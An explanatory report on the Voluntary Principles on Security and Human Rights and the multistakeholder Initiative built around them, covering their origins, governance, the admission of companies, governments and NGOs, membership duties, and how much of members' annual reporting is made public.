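# The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights: how a pledge shared by governments, companies and NGOs admits, reviews and expels its members

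## What the Voluntary Principles are and how the Initiative is run

The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights are a non-binding text from December 2000. They set out how oil, gas and mining companies should protect their staff and sites without abuses by the soldiers, police officers and private guards who provide security. Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) belong to the Voluntary Principles Initiative, a membership body that grew up around the text. Any company may apply the text without joining the Initiative, but members must report every year and answer questions from other members, and they can lose their membership.

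Suppose a company runs a gold mine in a remote district, and the state sends a police unit to guard it. The company pays the officers an allowance, feeds them and lends them trucks, perhaps because the government insists, but they take their orders from a police chief in the provincial capital. One morning people from a nearby village block the access road, and the officers drive up in the company's trucks and open fire. The company did not give the order and could not have overruled it, but it paid for the fuel and may well have known what the unit had done at its last posting.

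### How the text came about

Several large companies faced accusations over their security arrangements in the 1990s. In its statement welcoming the Voluntary Principles, Human Rights Watch named BP in Colombia and Shell and Chevron in Nigeria as companies criticized because their security providers had violated human rights. The US State Department and the UK Foreign Office opened talks in February 2000 and published the Principles that December. According to *Voluntary Principles at 25* (2025), an anniversary article by the Voluntary Principles Initiative, the two governments brought together people who until then had met mostly across protest lines or through investigative reporting.

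Human Rights Watch, itself a party to the talks, listed the other participants. The companies included BP, Royal Dutch/Shell, Chevron, Texaco, Enron, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan. Amnesty International, the Lawyers' Committee for Human Rights and International Alert came from the human rights side, an international federation of chemical, energy and mine workers' unions represented labour, and two business associations also took part. The list includes no government of a country where the wells and mines were located. No participant commanded the police in the example above, so the participants could agree only on how a company should deal with such police, not on how the police should behave. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, called the result a positive first step in an area with no standards at all.

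### What companies should do

The text of the Voluntary Principles is a seven-page appendix to the Initiative's rulebook, the *Governance Rules* (2024), and has three parts.

A company should start with a risk assessment that covers six things: the security risks to its people and property, the potential for violence, the human rights records of the forces in the area, the capacity of local courts and prosecutors to hold abusers to account, the roots of local conflicts, and the risk that equipment it hands over will be misused. At the gold mine, considering human rights records means finding out whether this police unit has ever fired on protesters. The company should do this before it lends anyone a truck.

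The second part deals with public security, meaning police and armed forces. It acknowledges that host governments may require or expect companies to help pay for their own protection. Companies should meet regularly with the forces, consult local communities about the effect of the security arrangements, and record and report any credible allegation of abuse to the appropriate host government authorities. The reporting duty is quite definite but awkward in practice, since the appropriate authority may be the ministry that sent the police.

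The third part covers private security, meaning guards the company hires. They should provide only preventive and defensive services and leave the work of soldiers and police to the state. Companies should check a security firm's background before hiring it, particularly its record on excessive force, and write the principles into the contract where appropriate.

The strength of the wording varies a good deal between police and private guards, even where the subject is the same:

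| Subject | Police and soldiers | Private guards |
|---|---|---|
| People credibly implicated in past abuses | Companies should "use their influence" to keep them out of company security | Security firms should not employ them as guards |
| Use of force | Companies should "use their influence" to promote the rule that force be strictly necessary and proportional | Guards should use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat |
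| Allegations of abuse | Companies should report credible ones and, "where appropriate", urge an investigation | Every allegation should go on record, and credible ones should get a proper investigation |
| Ending the relationship | No provision | Contracts should let the company end the relationship on credible evidence of abuse |

The strongest word the Principles use for companies' duties is "should". When it is attached to a specific act, a critic can still establish a breach, for example by showing that a company knew of a credible allegation and told no authority. This is harder when companies are told to "use their influence", because one polite letter to the interior ministry and ten years of lobbying both qualify, and the text contains no measure by which a critic could call the letter a breach. "Where appropriate" leaves the judgement to the company, and the duty to monitor what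 happens to equipment a company has supplied applies only "to the extent reasonable".

The soft wording is defensible because a company cannot promise that police officers it does not command will hold their fire. But it leaves the duties vaguest where the company has least control, and a dispute over a shooting by state police will tend to depend on how hard the company tried to prevent it.

Under the Governance Rules, neither the Voluntary Principles nor the rules themselves create legally binding obligations, international or domestic. Contracts with private security firms are a partial exception, because a principle copied into a contract binds the firm that signs it. However, the villagers are not a party to that contract, and the company has no such contract with the police.

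The rulebook uses firmer language for the duties of membership itself. Members "are required to" submit an annual report and to attend the yearly meeting or send a proxy. Governments and companies are also required to pay their contribution. It is far easier to prove that a member missed a report than that it failed to use its influence.

### Pillars, Plenary, Board and Secretariat

The Initiative groups its members into three "pillars": governments, companies and NGOs. The unions that took part in the 2000 talks have no pillar of their own. A newcomer normally spends some time as an Engaged Member, without a vote in the Plenary, before becoming a full member, called a "Participant" in the rulebook.

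All full members form the Plenary, the main decision-making body. It meets in person at least once a year, approves the annual work plan and makes the final decision on expelling a member. It aims for consensus. If that fails, it votes under rules that require broad support within every pillar, so that two pillars cannot outvote the third. The March 2026 meeting in London drew over 140 participants, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *From Global Dialogue to Country-Level Implementation* (2026). A government always chairs the Plenary, for one-year terms unless the Plenary decides otherwise. The United States handed the chair to the United Kingdom after two terms, according to the Initiative's *2025 Annual Plenary*.

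Between Plenaries the Board runs things. The 2024 rulebook still has its older name, the Steering Committee. Each pillar picks two to four full members to sit on it for terms of two years, and each pillar has four votes however many seats it fills. The Board meets at least four times a year, decides on applications and prepares most of what the Plenary votes on, including any proposal to suspend a member. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *How we are governed and operate* lists a full set of twelve in autumn 2026:

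- Canada, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States for the governments
- BHP, ExxonMobil, Fortescue and TotalEnergies for the companies
- the Centro para Democracia e Direitos Humanos of Mozambique, Green Advocates, the New Nigeria Foundation and Pact for the NGOs

The four states that hold government seats are all home to large extractive companies, as were the two that convened the original talks. Argentina, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ghana are full members but have no seat.

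The Secretariat does the daily work of organising meetings, taking minutes, handling applicants and supporting working groups in individual countries. In these groups, local officials, companies and NGOs discuss problems at particular sites. The Initiative has them in Brazil, Chile, Ghana and Nigeria, and launched another in Papua New Guinea in July 2026. Observers, such as the Red Cross (ICRC), the OECD and the mining industry's council, the ICMM, may attend certain proceedings but do not belong to the Plenary.

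The Voluntary Principles Association, a separate body incorporated in the Netherlands, handled the Initiative's finances and secured the services of the Secretariat. It had its own articles and board of directors, and the Governance Rules did not apply to it. Members admitted to the Initiative joined the Association automatically, and a member expelled from the Association would also lose its place in the Initiative. The Initiative's Board proposed a work plan, and once the Plenary approved it, the Association drew up a budget.

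The Association relied on outside contractors to run the Secretariat. It put the hosting of the Secretariat out to tender in May 2018 (Voluntary Principles Association, 2018), and in recent years the office has been in Ottawa. So the Initiative had no permanent employees for its first quarter-century. The people who kept its records and handled its disputes worked for a service provider whose contract could end.

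### Who belongs

During the British chairmanship of 2014–15, the Initiative had nine governments, 28 companies and ten NGOs, plus six Observers, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*.

The Initiative usually describes itself as having "over 75 Members and Observers". In July 2026, its *Who we are* listed 80: ten governments, 33 companies, 26 NGOs and eleven Observers. Eleven of the 69 members were still Engaged Members, who have no vote in the Plenary, which left 58 voting members (nine governments, 29 companies and 20 NGOs).

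Most of the growth since 2014 is in the NGO pillar, and much of it is recent. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Activities Report 2025/26* lists seven NGOs that moved up to full membership between April 2025 and March 2026, more than a third of the pillar's current voters. Many of the newer NGOs work in one country or region, including groups from Nigeria, Mozambique and Guatemala. The NGOs in the talks of 2000 were international campaigning and peace organisations, and two of them, Human Rights Watch and International Alert, are still members.

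There were also ten governments in April 2021, according to *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, a guide from the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH). The Netherlands and Norway were on that list but are missing from the 2026 list, which adds the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mozambique, though Mozambique is so far only an Engaged Member. Of the two countries that Human Rights Watch mentioned in 2000, Colombia is now a member and Nigeria is not, although the Initiative has a working group in Nigeria.

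Membership is a poor guide to how widely companies use the text. The anniversary article reports its use in more than 150 countries and in industries as far from mining as logistics and manufacturing, but this is the Initiative's own figure, and the article gives no breakdown of who applies the text or how thoroughly. Other organizations have also included the text in their standards, such as the OECD in its guidance on minerals from conflict areas. A customer can therefore require a company to follow the text even if the company has never dealt with the Initiative.

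### The move to the United States

At the end of 2024, the Board approved moving the Initiative's legal home from the Netherlands to the United States. The plan was to merge the Initiative and the Association into a single American entity with charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The Initiative expected lower costs, less bureaucracy and simpler registration of Board members. On 16 December 2024, the Board also approved a new procedure for handling alleged breaches by members, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Activities Report 2024-2025* (2025).

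As the other half of the plan, the Board decided in March 2025 to hire an executive director, the Initiative's first permanent employee, who would lead the change from a contracted Secretariat to an in-house one. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Request for Proposal for Executive Director Recruitment* (2025) invited recruitment consultants to bid for the search, with a ceiling of 30,000 dollars and a deadline of 17 November for a shortlist of three. The Dutch Association would still sign the consultant's contract.

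The search ended on 15 May 2026, when the Voluntary Principles Initiative (2026) announced that it had appointed Steven Malby, then deputy head of the human rights department at the UK Foreign Office, to start on 20 July. The Foreign Office had helped to write the Principles, and the UK government had held the Initiative's chair since the previous spring. By autumn the Initiative listed Malby as executive director with a staff of four, all of whom had worked in the contracted Secretariat.

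The legal half had made less progress, at least in public. In April 2026 the application for charitable status was still in progress. The Voluntary Principles Initiative had not announced in any news headline on its page *A Standard and a Multistakeholder Initiative*, the latest dated 28 September 2026, that the American entity had taken over from the Dutch one or that the merger was complete. It may have finished the paperwork without posting a notice. It had meanwhile begun to describe its governance in the terms of an incorporated body, with a "Board of Directors" and an "Annual General Meeting" each March.

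At least one member doubted that the organisation was in good shape. PAX (2026), a peace organisation that joined in January 2003 and sat on the Association's board during 2025, reaffirmed its commitment in its report for that year. But it also wrote that the Initiative had dealt with the challenges of its era twenty-five years ago and now had to confront present ones.

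## How companies, governments and NGOs are admitted

Until May 2006, a company or NGO could take part in the Plenary only if its home government belonged to the Initiative. BSR (2006), an American business association, announced the end of this rule in a press release that also listed all the members at the time: the governments of the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, sixteen companies and seven NGOs. All sixteen companies had a parent company in one of those four countries. BHP Billiton, headquartered in Melbourne, had both an Australian and a British parent company. The NGOs were American, British or Dutch.

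The release does not explain why the founders wanted the rule, but its main benefit was probably that every company in the Plenary sat with a government that had legal power over it and had endorsed the same text. Critics who failed to persuade a company could take their complaint to a ministry that already knew the subject.

The rule was a serious drawback for an initiative concerned with policing in places like Nigeria and Colombia. A Nigerian NGO could join only if Nigeria did, and host governments could not join until the same 2006 reform opened membership to them, on condition that they played an active part in a local process to support the Principles. The rule also shut out oil and mining companies from Canada, France, Italy and Brazil.

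Some of today's members would fail it. In *Mozambique and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Vandome and Vines (2021) remarked that France, Italy and Portugal had not joined, although France's TotalEnergies and Portugal's Galp were full members. France still has not joined, and TotalEnergies now has a seat on the Board. PAX is Dutch, and the Netherlands is no longer on the list of members.

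After the reform, the Initiative would only "strongly encourage" a new member's home government to join. The applicant had to commit to act in good faith, promote the Principles, implement them or help others do so, share its experience and report publicly at least once a year. Existing members also had to approve every admission by consensus, so one objection could keep an applicant out.

### The NGOs' complaint and the criteria of 2007

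The members had meanwhile failed to agree on detailed criteria. In February 2006, all seven members of the NGO pillar expressed regret about this in a joint statement, Amnesty International's *NGO Response to the Voluntary Principles Participation Criteria* (2006). The other signatories were the Fund for Peace, Human Rights First, Human Rights Watch, International Alert, Oxfam America and Pax Christi.

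They said they were "deeply disappointed" that the last Plenary had not finished the criteria, but they cautiously supported the latest draft. They wanted proper reporting guidelines, and a process for appointing investigative panels and recommending remedial measures when a member did not comply. They wanted all of this in operation by 2007 at the latest. Progress would largely determine whether they could stay in the long term.

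The panels were the most ambitious of these demands. With a panel, someone other than the company would have investigated a shooting like the one at the gold mine described earlier.

The Plenary adopted the criteria unanimously at its 2007 meeting in Washington. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights Plenary adopts Formal Participation Criteria*, the criteria contained minimum requirements for members, a procedure for disputes about a member's performance, accountability mechanisms and more transparent procedures for accepting new members. Members also promised to report publicly once they had settled the formal reporting criteria. The summary does not mention investigative panels. The sixteen participating companies it lists are the same as in May 2006, so dropping the home-government rule had not yet brought in any new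 ones.

Agreeing on criteria for governments took two more years. Bennett Freeman's *The Voluntary Principles at 10* (2010) credits the Oslo Plenary of spring 2009 with resolving this "fractious issue". It was difficult because a promise to "implement" the text commits a host government to far more than a home government. A home government can promote the text and press its companies to follow it, but a host government commands the police and soldiers the text is about.

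By then, host countries were a large part of the Initiative's plans. According to a press release on CSRwire (2009), that year's meeting welcomed plans for activities in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria. Of these governments, only Colombia's is a member today. The reporting criteria were also still missing. In March 2010, more than two years after the NGOs' deadline, Freeman was calling for "some reasonable and credible form of public reporting".

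### The duties of members

The Board approved the current list of duties in December 2025 and changed its title from Participation Criteria to Membership Obligations. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Membership Obligations*, a full member should:

1. promote the Voluntary Principles publicly
2. proactively implement them or assist in their implementation
3. attend the annual Plenary and, as its resources allow, other official meetings
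4. communicate publicly about its efforts at least once a year
5. submit an annual report to the Secretariat, normally by 30 April
6. present an Implementation Review, an account of its own successes and difficulties, to other members
7. take part in dialogue with other members and Observers
8. answer reasonable requests for information from other members in good time, subject to legal, confidentiality, safety and operational concerns
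9. pay its annual contribution
10. take part in any compliance review when the Board requests it

Engaged Members have nine duties. Eight are the same, and the other replaces the annual report and the Implementation Review. It says that an Engaged Member should follow its own pillar's requirements on reporting, reviews and national plans. An Engaged NGO does not have to submit an annual report to the Plenary.

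The criteria in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's May 2024 rulebook contained eight duties, including the Implementation Review, then called Verification. The 2025 criteria added duties to pay fees and cooperate with compliance reviews. The fee requirement changes little, because another part of the rulebook already required governments and companies to pay. The duty to cooperate matters more, because a member that ignores the Board's questions about a shooting now breaks a listed obligation, regardless of what happened in the shooting. The new list also omits the option of sending a proxy to the Plenary.

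The second duty, to implement the text, is the vaguest. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Categories of Membership* sets a minimum standard for companies, which must align their official policies with the Voluntary Principles and include human rights in every security risk assessment. If the assessment and talks with local communities reveal more than an insignificant risk of abuse, the company must take effective measures in proportion to that risk. Governments should support implementation and bring their own public security practices into line with the text. This commitment by governments goes further than what the participants agreed in 2000, when the text was guidance for companies.

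### How a company joins

Companies in mining, oil and gas, renewable energy and large-scale agriculture may apply for membership. Private security firms are ineligible, even though the third part of the Principles covers them. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Membership Application Window is Open Until September 15, 2025* (2025) also excludes individuals, consulting firms and educational institutions.

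Suppose that the company with the gold mine decides to join. There are two application windows a year, and it aims for the one that closes on 31 March 2027. Applying is free. It writes a narrative application that covers 23 points, among them:

- where it operates, and whether police or soldiers guard its sites
- how it has responded to current and past security and human rights problems
- who owns and runs it, including any shareholder with 5% or more if it is privately owned
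- whether any director or officer has held high public office in the past five years or is related to someone who has, down to cousins

Since January 2025, a company applying to join must also send a summary assessment of its security and human rights risks in high-risk places. According to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *New Process for the Admission of Companies into the VPI* (2025), applicants must now show a strong commitment before they can become Engaged Members. The Board looks for signs such as training, changes to human rights policies and adequate resources. The mine's owner would therefore have to describe the risk from the police unit at its gate and show that it had begun to address that risk.

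The Secretariat reads the application first and gives the company feedback. The application then goes to the Board, which consults the other members, considers publicly available information about the company and may ask for a presentation. The Board tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the application needs eight of the twelve votes, with at least two from each pillar. Three of the four NGO votes are therefore enough to block a company, whereas in 2006 a single NGO could have done so.

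From this point, the company follows the steps in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Engaged Corporate Membership Process* (2026), which the Board approved in December 2025. Within about a year of admission, the company presents its operations, policies and problems to members and Observers in a session of up to two hours. Two members, at least one from another pillar, review the presentation and ask questions. Members send recommendations to the Secretariat, which drafts an Implementation Plan for the Board to approve. The plan contains specific actions with deadlines, usually nine to twelve months away. After a check-in at six months, the company submits a written report and answers questions in a videoconference. It can then ask for full membership, and the Board has a month to review the request before voting.

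If every step takes as long as the Initiative considers normal, and the first decision takes a full year, our company becomes a full member around the summer of 2030. While it has "engaged" status, it pays half the usual fee. Under the 2024 rules, the Board could ask for the other half when the company became a full member, so the discount might only have delayed payment.

The Board gets most of its information from the company. The template for the company's written report suggests minimum lengths for subjects such as risk assessment and dealings with public security, which add up to 2,100 words. The report should include any completed or planned assessment of the company's performance, but the company need not commission one. Board members may visit a site if the company invites them. The company can apply for full membership before it has finished its plan, as long as it has made "reasonable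 progress".

The 2024 framework was stricter on paper than the 2025 process. It let the Board gather its own facts about an Engaged Company and, if it had serious questions, review the company's risk assessments in a closed session. Companies wrote their own plans, subject to the Board's approval, and reported on them every quarter. The 2025 process includes neither of the Board's two powers. Because the Board presented it as further guidance, those powers may well still apply under the framework, but a company that reads only the guidance would not know about them.

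The time limits also differ. Under the 2024 framework, a company had to qualify within a period covering one or two annual Plenaries, which the Board could extend by up to twelve months. The 2025 process allows two to five years and cites a 2019 revision as the source of this limit. That was the year the Initiative created the engaged category for companies. Companies now receive the longer period as guidance. Neither document specifies what happens to a company that runs out of time, though the 2024 framework provides for "every effort" to help a company that falls short, with the goal of eventually approving it.

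Gemfields, which mines rubies in Mozambique, went through an earlier version of this procedure. It was an Engaged Member in November 2021 and became a full member in 2023, so it spent more than a year in the engaged category. In November 2021 Vandome and Vines, two informed outsiders, expected both Gemfields and the Italian oil company Eni to become full members "in the near future", although they also reported that human rights organisations severely criticised the conduct of extractive industries in Mozambique.

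### Governments and their national plans

A government applies with a Letter of Intent. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rulebook suggests that the letter could cover the ministry in charge, the companies and security forces active in the country, the government's efforts to train, vet and oversee those forces, and first ideas for a national plan. The only formal entry criterion is a commitment to implement the Principles, or help implement them, and to act consistently with the rules. The Board assesses whether the government can meet its responsibilities and decides by the same voting rule it uses for companies.

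The admission requirements are less demanding for governments than for companies. Companies have to discuss their past and present human rights problems. The suggested contents of a government's letter include its experience with companies in conflict areas, but not abuses by its own police or army. The instruction to consider publicly available information is also missing for governments, although Board members can still do so.

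Once admitted as an Engaged Member, the government should submit a national plan within 18 months and update the Board on the drafting every quarter. If it misses the deadline, the Board and the Secretariat should work with it to produce one within another six months. The plan needs objectives, activities and a timetable, and the government should consult its own ministries, local companies, civil society and the embassies of member governments.

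A government's plan normally covers how it will implement the Principles at home and abroad and how it will promote them to others. It "might also include" laws on the conduct of security providers, the promotion of international rules on the use of force, and an explanation of how the government investigates and prosecutes abusers. These optional elements are surely the ones that matter to someone living next to a mine.

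A government becomes a full member, with a vote, when the Board approves its plan. It does not have to carry out any of the plan first, although the framework describes the process as developing and implementing a plan. A company, by contrast, has to make reasonable progress to get a vote. Once a government is a full member, the Board sets a timetable for its progress reports and may recommend an assessment, such as a visit by a group of members.

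If an Engaged Government does not keep its commitments, the Board may decide, case by case, to end the process. The government can apply again at any time.

Admission can take years, as it did for Mozambique. Its government first considered joining in 2015 and signalled in 2021 that it intended to become an Engaged Member. Vandome and Vines listed the attractions of joining as investor confidence and support for diplomatic aims, such as a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The Initiative admitted Mozambique in May 2024.

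The eighteen months ended in November 2025. In December, a delegation of members travelled to Maputo and to Pemba, in the northern province of Cabo Delgado, where the state is fighting an insurgency. According to the Voluntary Principles Initiative, the government reaffirmed its commitment to developing a national plan, which means it had not yet produced one. The extra six months ran out in May 2026, and in July the Initiative still listed Mozambique as an Engaged Member. Ghana, the first African member, first engaged with the Initiative in 2014 and joined about two years later, in 2016.

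The delegation included the governments of the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the United States and Canada, and the NGOs Centro para Democracia e Direitos Humanos (CDD), Pact, the Fund for Peace and Search for Common Ground. CDD organised the visit and supports working groups in both cities. Six of these eight were on the Board in autumn 2026, so half the Board that would vote on Mozambique's plan had visited the country to encourage its government.

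Two more Board members, ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies, were among the major companies that Vandome and Vines counted in Mozambique. Under the 2024 rules, a Board member should abstain from a vote on a "fellow Participant" with which it has a relevant financial relationship. Mozambique is not yet a Participant, so the rule, read literally, would not stop either company from voting on the plan of a government that regulates its business.

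### NGOs and the test of independence

NGOs must answer the most detailed questions about who they are. An applicant sends its registration papers, constitution, latest annual report, a list of main donors and short biographies of its board and key staff. It must answer the same question as companies about public office-holders and their relatives. It must also confirm that it has the capacity and interest to review applications and attend meetings, even when these don't concern its own country.

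The 2024 framework required an NGO to be free of ties that would compromise its ability to defend victims and hold companies and governments to account. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's newer *Framework for Admission of New NGOs* (2025) also defines an NGO as a body that meets its country's legal requirements for non-profits, acts independently under an independent board, is accountable to local communities, and advances human rights or similar norms. The Initiative's Board makes the final decision, with advice from the NGO pillar.

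An annex lists questions for NGO applicants. One is whether the applicant's three main reasons for joining include hopes of service contracts or funding from the other pillars, which can be grounds for exclusion. Others are whether its board members receive money from other members or have family ties to them, and whether politically active people hold key positions. As an optional check, the annex suggests using the definitions of an NGO that technology firms such as Microsoft use for their NGO packages. The NGO pillar and the Board reserve the right to vet an applicant even if it answers every question correctly, so it can still be rejected.

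These questions matter because companies and governments that wanted a quieter NGO pillar could fill it with groups that depend on their grants, and the pillar has grown quickly. But one question weakens the test: whether the Initiative's working group in the applicant's country, if there is one, has approved the application. Local companies and officials sit in these working groups, and an NGO that had publicly accused one of them might struggle to get approval. The alternative is a letter of recommendation from a recognised NGO.

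An Engaged NGO must wait at least a year after admission, barring exceptional circumstances, before it can write to the Board to ask for full membership. The letter must give its reasons, its record of promoting the Principles and its plans for contributing. If the NGO has not asked after three years, its membership lapses unless the Board extends it. No implementation plan or fee is required.

Full members in the NGO pillar may take money from companies and governments in the Initiative. According to the rulebook, dialogue between the pillars may require such funding. Members have to disclose what they receive each year, and both they and the funder should withdraw from decisions where the money creates a conflict of interest. An NGO applying to join, however, can be refused if it hopes for such funding.

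### New business with an applicant

To prevent members and applicants from doing each other favours, the rulebook also bars members from entering into new commercial financial relationships with an applicant immediately before it applies or while its application is under review. For example, a mining company should not give a small NGO a consulting contract in the week that the Board discusses the NGO's application.

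The rule is less strict for applicants, who should refrain from new commercial relationships with members "to the extent practicable". If they enter into one anyway, they have to disclose it promptly in an amended letter. The same contract could therefore put the member in breach even though the applicant had complied.

For companies and governments, the members' ban is close to unworkable if read literally. Oil companies often form joint ventures with one another, and a government that applies may be negotiating a gas licence with a member. It would be strange to delay a licence for months because the government had applied to join, and I suspect nobody expects that. The ban covers only the application to join, so it also appears to end when the applicant becomes an Engaged Member. It does not cover the later decision on full membership, which is put to a vote.

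The applicants' half of the rule is still in the NGO framework of July 2025. The members' half comes from the 2024 rulebook, as does the whole procedure for governments, which the Initiative does not appear to have replaced. Companies and NGOs have had newer texts since 2025. In autumn 2026, the three routes compare as follows:

| | Companies | Governments | NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Narrative on 23 points and a summary risk assessment | Letter of Intent | Registration papers, annual report, donors, board members |
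| Time as an Engaged Member | Two to five years | 18 months to submit a plan, plus six if late | One to three years |
| Fee while engaged | Half | Reduced, and only for wealthier OECD members | None |
| What earns full membership | Reasonable progress on an Implementation Plan | An approved national plan | A letter setting out past and future contributions |
| If the applicant stalls | No stated consequence | The Board may end the process | Membership lapses unless the Board extends it |

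### Does staged entry keep anyone out?

An engaged stage could filter out uncommitted applicants by exposing them before they get a vote. It could also make joining easier by letting an organisation appear on the public list of members before it has done much.

The best evidence that the admission process filters applicants would be a count of those rejected and of Engaged Members that never became full members. Outsiders cannot easily compile one, because the Initiative's documents are confidential unless the Board or the Plenary releases them. The membership figures for July 2026, when eleven of 69 members were still at the Engaged stage, are a weak substitute. They are consistent with most members passing through that stage to full membership, but they would look much the same if the Board rejected half of all applicants at the first vote.

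The rules offer better evidence, and most of it points towards easier entry. Companies pay half the fee, and the frameworks for companies and governments both aim at eventual approval. An applicant that the Board rejects may try again at any time. Mozambique owes no fee because it is not in the OECD, so the only consequence of missing its deadline is that it still has no vote. Companies are screened mainly at the first decision, especially since the Board raised the threshold in January 2025. NGOs are screened mainly by the test of independence, which also comes at the start.

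There is a good case for making entry easy, at least for governments, because a demanding test would keep out the states whose forces commit abuses. A country with a clean record and well-trained police has little to learn from the Initiative. Vandome and Vines argued that companies' efforts in Mozambique would remain small and inconsistent without government leadership. They also warned that membership alone would not significantly improve human rights there, and that checking whether anyone was following the Principles would require a free press and open civic space. An Engaged Government does not have to provide either to stay on the list.

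The engaged stage protects the Plenary's votes because a government cannot vote until the Board has approved its national plan. A formal decision needs 75% of the full members present in each pillar, so when nine voting governments are present, three can block it. A host government that joined to shield its own forces from criticism would need only two allies to block a decision.

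## What members report each year and how much of it is public

Every full member must send the Secretariat a report by 30 April each year on its efforts in the previous calendar year. A member that fails to do so can eventually lose its vote. Members first used draft guidelines for these reports before the 2010 Plenary, around the time that Freeman was calling for credible public reporting. The guidelines were meant to support transparency about members' efforts, help members write their reports and make it easier to exchange good practices, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Summary of Voluntary Principles Implementation Efforts During 2012*, which does not list checking what members wrote among these purposes.

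In those years all three pillars reported against the same list, and governments and NGOs had to cover only seven of its items. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rulebook gives each pillar its own list, with 14 items for companies (and two more for Engaged Companies), 12 for governments and 13 for NGOs.

### What a company has to write

The 2024 guidelines for companies have five sections:

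- **Commitment (items 1–3):** a public statement of support, and examples of promoting the Principles inside the company and internationally
- **Policies and procedures (items 4–8):** company policy, risk assessment, the reporting of incidents, the hiring of private guards, and the investigation and remedy of incidents
- **Country implementation (items 9–13):** an overview of selected countries, talks with local people and officials, arrangements with guards and police, training, and reviews of progress at individual sites
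- **Lessons (item 14):** optional
- **Progress of Engaged Companies (items 15–16):** only for companies that do not yet have a vote

Most items have a guidance note with more detailed suggestions. Companies are expected to cover the items in the first three sections. The notes are optional, although companies writing "robust and fulsome" reports will duly consider them. The difference between expected and optional content matters most for incidents.

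Suppose the owner of the gold mine is now a full member, and the police at its gate have shot four villagers. The company can satisfy items 6 and 8 without mentioning the shooting. Under item 6, it has to describe its "procedure or mechanism" for reporting such incidents, so it can explain that the site manager fills in a form and the head of security forwards it to the interior ministry. Item 8 covers its procedure for investigating incidents and providing a remedy.

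Only the notes cover the outcomes of incidents. A company may describe what it reported to the authorities and how the matter ended, for a single incident or in aggregate, and should be "mindful of legitimate and evident company concerns", such as confidentiality, safety, legal or political problems, and effects on local communities. A police shooting could easily raise all of these concerns, and the company judges whether any of them applies.

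The company also chooses which countries to describe, since item 9 is an overview of operations "selected for reporting". The note to item 9 recommends choosing different sites from the year before, where applicable. Under a stricter note to item 13, the sites a company assesses should be a reasonably representative sample, which may include a proportional number of "problem locations". A footnote links this note to mandatory content in a separate framework, so it may be more than a suggestion. But the company need only "consider" whether to report on the countries in that sample, so it could assess a problem location in one country and report on a quiet site in another.

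Under item 15 of the guidelines, Engaged Companies, which had no vote, had to explain why they had not yet met certain requirements for companies and give a timeline for meeting them. Full members had no such item.

In December 2025, the Board approved a new edition of the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Reporting Guidelines* (2026). It drops the section on Engaged Companies, which now report separately, and adds three optional items on human rights defenders, working groups in individual countries, and gender. The items on incidents and remedies are unchanged.

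### The lists for governments and NGOs

Under the fourth item, the most important for governments, a government should describe how it prevents, investigates, punishes and redresses abuses within its territory or jurisdiction by third parties, including companies and "public and private security providers". For a host government, this includes explaining what happens to police officers who shoot villagers. But the item concerns the steps the government takes in general, and none of the twelve items requires a list of incidents.

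NGOs should describe their efforts to hold other members accountable, as well as their work on risk assessments and the rule of law. Governments and NGOs should also report on their last review by other members, including the points reviewers raised. The list of what companies should report does not include this.

### Who can read the reports

The Secretariat posts each full report on a password-protected part of the Initiative's website, where members can read it but the public cannot.

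A member may also publish a version of its report on the open part of the site, and this version "may be modified" from the one other members see. The guidelines set no limit on the changes and do not require the member to mark them. A company could therefore tell other members about the four villagers but leave them out of the public version, and outsiders would not know that anything had been omitted.

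The Secretariat also writes a public summary of all the reports. The summary must not name any member, and the Secretariat sends the draft to all members for "agreement and sign-off" before publication. This means a company can object to an unflattering anecdote even though the summary doesn't name the company.

Members must separately communicate with the public each year. Publishing the annual report is one way to do this, but the rules prescribe no form or minimum content. The Fund for Peace (2026), an NGO member, listed several public updates from 2025, including updates on a meeting with Ghana's minister of lands and natural resources and on the delegation to Mozambique. Such updates show that a member is active, but a company could meet the requirement with similar news without publishing anything about incidents at its sites.

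Confidentiality also covers what members say to one another. All proceedings are on a "non-attribution and non-quotation basis", and members may not pass confidential documents to outsiders unless the law requires it. The Board and the Plenary need a member's express permission to release a document that is mainly about that member's activities. A member that publishes its own report must leave out confidential information about other members unless they consent.

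People do not always follow the rule on quotation strictly. *Moving Beyond Voluntarism* (2022), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business by the moderator of a panel at that year's annual meeting, quotes "one corporate executive" who asked why members kept calling the principles voluntary. It withholds the executive's name, but the rule, read strictly, also forbids the quotation.

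The guidelines also provide that the reports are "not intended to grade" one member's implementation against another's, so companies do not have to count incidents in the same way, or at all. Even a reader with the password would therefore struggle to tell which of two mining companies had the worse year. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Reporting Guidelines* (2023) already contained this wording about grading, and the December 2025 revision kept it.

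### What the public summary contains

The latest summary, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2024 Annual Reports Highlights* (2025), mostly describes good practice. One company set up a WhatsApp hotline that accepts voice messages, so that people who cannot read can complain. Another revised its night patrols after repeated complaints about aggressive guards.

The summary does mention some abuses. In one case, a guard's misconduct during a confrontation with artisanal miners, who dig by hand or with simple tools, led to a full investigation, disclosure to stakeholders, disciplinary action and more training. The summary does not identify the country or company, or explain what the guard did, whether anyone was hurt, or whether the miners received anything. Someone who lived near the mine might recognise the incident, but other readers could not investigate it.

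The newer summary's main text gives no total for deaths, injuries or allegations. It lists the most common subjects of complaints, including land access, compensation, environmental damage and misconduct by security forces, but gives no figures for them. The 2012 summary didn't name members either, but it followed the guidelines item by item and sometimes covered a whole pillar, as when it reported that every company used risk assessments. The newer one relies on phrases such as "several Members" without giving a number.

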